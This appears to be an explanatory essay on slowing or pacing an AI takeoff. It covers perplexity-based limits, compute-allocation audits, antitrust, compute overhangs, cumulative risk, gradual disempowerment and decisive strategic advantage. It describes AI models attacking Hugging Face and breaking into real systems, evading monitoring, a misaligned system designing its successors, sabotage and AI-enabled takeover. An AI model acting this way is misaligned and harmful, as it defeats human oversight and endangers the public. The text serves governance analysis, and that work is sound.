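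Human approval limits how far AI development can go without people. The "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" that Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* have the same aim. Approval slows a takeoff only by the time people take to decide. Comprehension audits could test whether they understand what they approve. Approval alone doesn't limit how much each generation advances. Governments could limit this by restricting how much abilities may increase within a given period, an option Chan and colleagues recommend considering.

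A full halt is the simplest limit to define. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland and colleagues, describes one version in which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. The paper treats this as a stopgap until a regulator has something better. A company can also halt its own work. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Their essay didn't name anyone outside the company who would verify such steps.

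### The argument over perplexity

A checkpoint needs a measure of ability that several companies can use. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between three equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

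The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one of several measures. He also quotes a METR employee who considers it better than computing power alone, because much of the recent progress has come from using chips more efficiently. A company can't get around a limit on perplexity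 by training the same model with less computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but raised three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI's older models show how much leaving out reinforcement learning can matter. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

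| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

Kaplan pointed out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable (reported by the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

Kaplan's next concern was that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. This trick would be obvious to auditors, but they would find it harder to judge a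 company that changed how its model splits up text, since the company might have a legitimate reason.

Kaplan also warned that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In addition to loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to know how much of the work of building new models is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

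Larsen and colleagues share some of these concerns. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite a limit on perplexity. They still support such a limit because companies could extend an incomplete standard later. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily solve this problem by creating a shared test.

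The remaining disagreement is about whether an incomplete limit would do harm in the meantime. It might do harm if companies responded by moving chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which is riskier. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so the limit might not change their behaviour much.

### Researchers' doubts about red lines

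Pachocki's limits are an example of what AI policy experts call red lines, which should trigger a strong response if a developer crosses them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations about such limits in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea.

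Their main doubt was whether a limit could be both enforceable and tied to the actual danger. A vague limit such as "no autonomous self-improvement" is hard to enforce, since even ordinary software can help improve AI. A precise one, such as a score on a particular test, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. The perplexity proposal has this problem, because companies can measure loss to several decimal places without knowing which value is dangerous.

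Researchers also worried about timing. A government that sets a limit too early may block useful work and lead people to ignore the next warning, but one that waits until the danger is obvious may act too late. One researcher at an AI company expected that any threshold set in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare".

A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Red lines don't adapt to new circumstances, but they also leave no room to argue for exceptions, which may be valuable when a company is under pressure to continue.

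Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reports are more flexible than fixed limits, but they don't slow anything down unless someone acts on them. The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most who accepted did so before AI had visibly sped up AI research, so their views may have changed.

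### Why slowing is worth most just before the danger

A developer can use up its lead only once, so the timing of a slowdown matters. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

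The closer a system is to being dangerous, the more people can learn from it about dangerous systems. But once a system could do irreversible harm, it might do so during any month spent studying it. A delay is therefore most useful shortly before that point. Nine extra months would make a one-month final stage ten times as long, but would lengthen a ten-year period before it by less than a tenth.

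It is hard to know when the final stretch begins. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face attack could be able to take over the entire internet. By that estimate, the dangerous stretch could begin as early as March 2027. A developer that slows down too late may not get another chance, so it has reason to start before the evidence is conclusive. It also has reason to keep some of its lead in reserve, since slowing down too early would waste part of it.

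*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company moves computing power from capabilities research to safety research, each new ability arrives later, so safety researchers have more time to prepare. But the world also spends longer at each level of ability, exposed to whatever risk that level carries. If the company takes the computing power from customers instead, it can do more safety research without changing when new abilities arrive.

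In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best of the tested rules that also slow capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. In this model, then, the amount of safety research seems to matter much more than the delay.

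That result depends on how well computing power can substitute for time. If researchers have to finish one experiment before they can design the next, or if AI-written results have to wait for human reviewers, doubling the computing power won't halve the time they need. The initial risks of 75% and 25% are also assumptions, as is the rate at which computing power produces useful safety knowledge.

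### Starting early to get a slower takeoff

Some people have argued instead for developing AI sooner so that the takeoff will be slower. In the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that an earlier start would probably have this effect because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is a large supply of chips that developers could suddenly put to much better use once they found the right algorithm.

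Suppose a developer discovers how to build an AI researcher, and running a useful team of them takes 10,000 chips. If the developer has only 10,000 chips, it can run one team and has to wait for more chips to run another. If the discovery comes ten years later, when the developer has ten million chips, it can run a thousand teams on the first day.

Altman also expected an earlier start to make coordination easier. In 2023, the leading developers were a handful of Western companies, most of which took the risks of AI seriously. Finally, on this argument, time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because people can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to respond to problems they can see. If AI arrived two years earlier but the takeoff lasted two years instead of one, people would have one year less overall but one more year with powerful systems.

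The expansion of data centres since 2023 has weakened the case for moving quickly. The argument was that waiting would be dangerous because a large supply of chips would build up, while chips would remain fairly scarce if AI advanced early. But better AI gave investors a reason to pay for many more chips, so moving quickly helped create that large supply. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They calculate that once AI can do expert-level research for about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

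Part of the argument still holds, because those chips have been in use. AI improved in steps as the data centres grew, and people could study each generation, including the models that broke into real systems in 2026. If developers had waited, the same discoveries might have come later and more suddenly, using chips built for other purposes, though nobody can check this.

The prediction about coordination looks less accurate. China is now a major concern in almost every plan for slowing down, and the number of companies at the frontier has made agreement difficult. The strategy also relied on the leading companies slowing down once their systems became dangerous, and in late 2026 they were still debating how to do that.

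Someone could make the same argument today. If the supply of chips triples every year, delaying a takeoff by two years means it begins with nine times as many chips. But this is also an argument for limiting the supply of chips. Advanced chips depend on a small number of factories and suppliers, so governments could probably restrict them more easily than new algorithms.

### Rival companies and rival countries

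Competition is the most common objection to slowing down. A company that acts alone may lose its lead, customers and investors, so Amodei wants shared rules. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because employees and customers prefer careful developers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this sometimes works but considers the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

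Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Even if Amodei is sincere, common limits could protect whichever company is ahead when they take effect. Laws and outside enforcement would reduce this problem, but Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow down every company except one it favoured.

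The dispute about China is partly over how much time safety requires. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very low would probably take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused and was determined to race, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

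Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the US lead should be measured in computing power, not months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how fast a country can progress. A country that slows down but keeps its chips can speed up again if it has to.

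Suppose Chinese developers spend 64% of their computing power on capabilities research and US companies obey a 15% cap. By a rough calculation, the United States would still have about twice as much total computing power for this research. But if five US companies had equal shares and China pooled all its chips, each US company would have less than half as much as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this possibility, along with the risks that export controls fail and that the United States misjudges its lead.

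### Checking that everyone complies

Nobody can rely on a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log everything they run on their chips, classify each job as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. Independent auditors would verify the figures.

Classifying the work is harder than counting the chips because an experiment may make AI both safer and more capable, and a company can train its next model on conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it has other benefits, but they admit that many cases would be borderline.

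*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all methods of slowing a takeoff, including those that don't limit computing power, need verified records of how companies use their computing power. For example, if a rule allowed only older models to do AI research, a company could obey it on the chips that auditors monitored and use its newest model on the others.

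Basic audits might be enough for a company that wants to show it is behaving well, but not for one that is trying to cheat. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tries to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%. This would weaken the cap but still leave capabilities research far below the 64% in their example. Verifying an international agreement would be harder, because governments could deny inspectors access or conceal whole data centres.

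### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If AI companies agreed to delay better products, a court might see this as similar to an agreement to limit production, even if their purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support.

Each company is free to slow down on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt individually, which is less legally risky than a joint agreement. Acting individually isn't a complete defence, because courts can infer a secret agreement if companies behave alike and there is other evidence of collusion.

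A law that required every company to slow down would avoid most of this problem, since the companies would be following a rule rather than making a deal. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require this "with essentially no further preparation", though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. But a broad exemption might allow companies to fix prices or keep out new competitors, so Congress would have to specify what they could discuss and who would supervise them.

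### Does a pause store up faster progress?

Critics also say that a pause only postpones progress, which then arrives all at once. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and resume it later in a worse position. Leicht prefers rules that let development speed up or slow down depending on how well society is coping.

Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away. A government stops companies from training more capable models for 12 months, but researchers keep finding better algorithms at half their usual rate. When the pause ends, companies can immediately use six months' worth of stored progress. They then need another 18 months to build dangerous AI, so it arrives after 30 months, and the 12-month pause has delayed it by only six. The sudden jump in capability when the pause ends may also make earlier safety tests less useful. During the pause, someone could steal the unused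 algorithms and give them to a developer that isn't taking part.

Larsen and colleagues accept that almost every method has this problem. Under a cap, companies accumulate chips they could switch back to research, and under a compulsory delay, they accumulate models they aren't yet allowed to use. A perplexity limit leaves them with unused algorithms, and Larsen and colleagues would much prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They argue that a delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

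How a limit ends can therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. If a government lifted a 15% cap overnight, a company could return to spending 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, more than four times as much as the day before. If the cap instead rose by five percentage points every three months, getting back to 64% would take two and a half years, and evaluators could stop the increases whenever they had concerns about a new model.

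## Dangers that grow when a takeoff lasts longer

Slowing a takeoff gives people more time to make AI safe, but it also exposes them for longer to AI that isn't safe yet. In that time, more developers can build dangerous systems, and people can hand over so many decisions to AI that they struggle to take them back. A long takeoff could therefore leave people with less control than a short one, unless they reduce the danger faster than it grows.

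### How risk adds up

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% every month. This number is an illustration, not an estimate, and so are the others in this example. The chance of at least one disaster within n months is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 6% for a takeoff of 6 months and 45% for one of 60 months.

The monthly chance will probably fall if people use the time well. If safety work steadily halves it every year, the 60-month figure drops to about 16%. Even a takeoff that never ended would carry a total risk of little more than 16%, because the later months add almost nothing. But 16% is still much more than the six-month takeoff's 6%, and the monthly chance would have to halve about every four months for the five-year takeoff to be as safe.

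This comparison favours the short takeoff because it assumes that a month is equally dangerous in both, even though the short takeoff fits the same rise in ability into a tenth of the time. If the danger comes with each step in ability, such as putting a new and poorly understood system to work, the total risk depends on the number of steps rather than the number of months. Ten steps with a 5% risk each give a total risk of about 40%, whether they take 6 months or 60. If the longer takeoff leaves time for tests that cut the risk of each step to 2%, the total falls to 18%.

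Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model that covers both kinds of risk. Let v be the speed of technological progress. If policy stays the same, the risk per month is proportional to v^ζ, where ζ sets how much more dangerous each month becomes when progress speeds up. The time that people spend at each level of technology is proportional to 1/v. Multiplying the two gives

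total risk ∝ v^(ζ − 1)

| ζ | Monthly risk if progress is twice as fast | Total risk if progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 2 | quadruples | doubles |

Total risk here means the sum of the monthly risks. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, but it could be above 1 if people short of time skip some safety checks and rush the rest.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are mostly optimistic about speed because faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and makes societies richer, which lets them give up more for safety. In a 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of progress with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

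However, this result is about progress in all technologies at once, including protective ones. The 2024 version also has an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up, and there acceleration can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. An AI takeoff may be closer to this example, since institutions and human reviewers would not speed up along with AI research.

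### More developers reach dangerous abilities

A longer takeoff gives other developers time to catch up with the leader. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the best closed models. The gap may be wider for cyber abilities such as hacking. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten.

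If a closed model gains a dangerous ability on the first day of a six-month takeoff, and open models take six months to match it, the takeoff ends before anyone can download an equivalent. In a five-year takeoff with the same lag, people could download one for the last four and a half years. AISI points out that releasing a dangerous open-weight model creates a permanent risk, because nobody can recall the copies.

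Having more developers also means more chances for something to go wrong. Ten independent developers that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster every month create as much risk in one year as one developer would in ten years. Developers who arrive later may also be less careful than the first.

Defenders with early access to the best closed models can use the gap to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a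 week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

The hospital's problem is a reason to prefer a longer takeoff, if somebody pays for the repairs. A short takeoff might outpace the spread of open models, but it would leave the hospital no time to prepare for whatever the leading developer's own systems did. Policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk did not seem to cover open models, The Next Web reported in August 2026.

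### How safeguards wear down

Competition can weaken safeguards a little at a time. Suppose two companies each review new models for four weeks. One cuts this to three weeks and gains customers, so the other does the same. After two more rounds, both review for one week, and neither has an advantage over the other. Companies need time to notice and respond to each other's cuts, so a longer takeoff allows more rounds.

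A longer takeoff gives companies more time to weaken their safeguards, but it also allows more time for common rules that would stop them. A takeoff of a year or two might be the worst in this respect, since companies could weaken their safeguards several times before a legislature passed its first law. Companies could reach voluntary agreements sooner, but a company under pressure can abandon them.

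People can also get used to danger. Suppose a regulator accepts any new system that is at most 10% riskier than the one before it. No single approval looks reckless, but after 24 approvals the newest system could be almost ten times as risky as the first. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every system with a fixed limit rather than with its predecessor.

Quiet periods make habituation worse because they seem more reassuring than they are. If the chance of disaster were 5% a month, there would still be a 54% chance of a year without one. Many people would then reasonably point out that the earlier warnings had not come true.

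The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which smaller harms from manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and one visible accident could end years of complacency.

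This makes a smooth slide into disaster less likely, but Jedlička doesn't conclude that a long takeoff would be calm. Just expecting very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI exists. A longer takeoff would give people more time both to resist and to fight one another.

### Handing over authority one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it and no system made a sudden jump in ability. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. Employers need workers, whose pay makes up about 60% of US GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who might refuse an order.

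If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition also discourages close human oversight. A company that insists on it could lose business to one that doesn't, and a country could fear falling behind its rivals.

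Each step in handing work over to AI can be sensible. An agency that pays disability benefits, for example, might first have AI sort the applications, and then let it decide the simple ones. Later it might have the AI decide appeals, because people have been waiting for months, and draft new rules, because it has handled the most cases. The agency could reverse any one of these changes fairly quickly. But after ten years, hardly any of its staff would ever have decided a case, and reversing all the changes would mean training a new workforce with few people left to teach it.

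Other institutions may not correct the problem. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them even richer.

People can depend on AI without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to get it back. The benefits agency is far from meeting this definition, since a parliament could still pay to rebuild it.

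Little evidence exists so far on how much authority people have handed over to AI. In a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found users who treated the AI as an authority, including some who appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, the potential for this kind of harm rose over time, for unknown reasons. AISI reports that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. But *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) finds too little evidence to say how often people delegate decisions to AI. A user taking bad personal advice is also a much smaller problem than a society losing the ability to govern itself.

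### Who would lose power?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that a gradual process would disempower everyone. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies, chips and land, and AI could invest on their behalf. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned. More likely, a small number of owners, executives and officials would hold most of the power.

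Davidson asks how the few people left with power would then lose it. If their AI systems were honest and did what these people wanted, the systems would warn them of the danger, and a few dozen people should be able to agree on a way to avoid it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI that really is aligned could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

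Ownership may protect people less than Davidson suggests, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. People can also keep formal authority after they lose real power. British tax officials still work in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and a revolution, though, so this isn't a good example of people losing power without noticing.

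In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the original paper says the main uncertainty is whether cooperation problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several countries in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might find an agreement that people had missed. They might also make more sophisticated threats, or convince each government that sharing power would eventually leave it helpless.

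Davidson's point about ownership makes it less plausible that humans will lose all influence, but it offers little reassurance to anyone outside the small group of owners. Davidson also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. That is true only if people notice the danger while they can still act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over weapons could go undetected until people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking these losses over time.

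Companies and governments could also start handing over decisions to AI after a short takeoff, when it would be far more capable and the temptation would be stronger. In a longer takeoff, they would make some of their early mistakes with weaker systems.

### Could a small lead still be decisive?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a slow takeoff could give one developer a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. Many people expect a slow takeoff to prevent this because rivals would always be close behind.

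Kokotajlo argued from the Industrial Revolution that a country 30 years ahead of all the others might have conquered them. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If an AI takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years could be enough for conquest.

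A developer could build such a lead without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use all the ideas that others published while keeping its own secret. Spies might not prevent this, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Rivals could pool their research, but Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. On this basis, he gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over, even in a slow takeoff.

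Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his "original argument was wrong" because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a developer has 100 secret ideas. If its rivals find 100 ideas a year, they need a year to catch up. If AI lets them find 1,000 a year, they need about five weeks, and the developer would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

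Kokotajlo compares this to two cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the time gap shrinks a lot. The wind stands for ideas that everyone can use.

The correction supports the view that rivals would have time to react, but it doesn't settle the question. One commenter asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas, which can keep growing, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe." A company that did 30% of the important research would also depend less on the progress it shares with rivals. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control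 of one through lobbying and other influence.

Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which is near the bottom of Kokotajlo's original range. A lead that short can be decisive only if the takeoff is very fast, and a leading company's closest rival may be less far behind than the best open model.

### What a short takeoff does to power and mistakes

A lead of the same length matters much more in a short takeoff than in a long one. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten equal doublings of ability, and the leader stays six months ahead of its nearest rival. The table also shows how far ability rises during an eight-week investigation of a fault.

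| Length of takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage over its rival | Rise in ability during the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| One month | about 1,000 times | the takeoff ends first |
| One year | 32 times | almost threefold |
| Ten years | 1.4 times | about 11% |

In the one-month takeoff, the leader finishes five months before its rival starts. Whoever controls the leader's systems could seize power before other companies or governments understood what had happened. In the past, a coup required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, but sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs. If the AI had its own aims, the people running the project might lose control along with everyone else.

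A ten-year takeoff gives rivals time to copy the leader's methods, form alliances or pass laws against dangerous uses. They could also attack before they fall too far behind. If the leader is only slightly ahead in ability, more developers have dangerous systems, which makes it harder to protect against both concentrated power and widespread misuse at the same time.

Early mistakes are also harder to correct in a short takeoff. If the first system has a harmful goal that its developer missed, it may help design the second, which then helps design the third. In the one-year takeoff, ability would almost triple during an eight-week investigation, and the faulty system might already have a successor by the end. In the ten-year takeoff, the developer could still withdraw the first system.

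Davidson considers takeovers and coups more urgent than gradual disempowerment because by the time people see clear signs of a takeover or coup, it may be too late, and powerful people or AI systems will be working to prevent a correction. Kokotajlo has argued that a slow takeoff could end in domination, but he still favours more time. According to Lawfare, he and his colleagues recommend delaying superintelligence in "AI 2040", a policy roadmap in which the United States and China open their AI research to each other to prevent a race.

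### How to tell whether extra time is lowering the risk

The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that the monthly chance of a disaster was below 1%, people would need almost 300 months, or about 25 years, without one. They therefore have to look at smaller problems and how well they can correct them.

| What to measure | Sign that risk is falling | How the result could mislead |
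|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage | overseers catch a larger share with each generation | real sabotage is harder to spot |
| Time to find a fault | it shrinks faster than the generation time | nobody counts faults that stay hidden |
| Harmful behaviour in realistic tests | newer models do better even when they don't suspect a test | developers misjudge what the models suspect |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | defenders finish before open models gain the ability to attack it | attackers find weaknesses that nobody listed |
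| Developers with dangerous systems | all of them meet a common safety standard | secret projects are missing from the count |
| Decisions that AI makes | people can take them back in regular trials | the trials include only easy cases |

Several of these would have to improve together, because a company might catch more sabotage every year while the number of developers with dangerous systems grew faster. The speed of improvement also matters, since halving the monthly risk every year in the first example still left the five-year takeoff more dangerous than the six-month one.

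Kulveit and colleagues suggest further society-wide metrics, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. They also propose tracking the complexity of laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. None of these metrics has an obvious level at which it becomes dangerous, and a rise could simply mean that AI is useful.

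Trials in which staff take decisions back from the AI are easier to interpret. The benefits agency could have its staff handle a random sample of cases without AI every year, and record how long they took and how many they got wrong. If the staff needed a week one year and a month the next, the agency would know that taking decisions back was becoming harder, even if the AI had never made a serious mistake.
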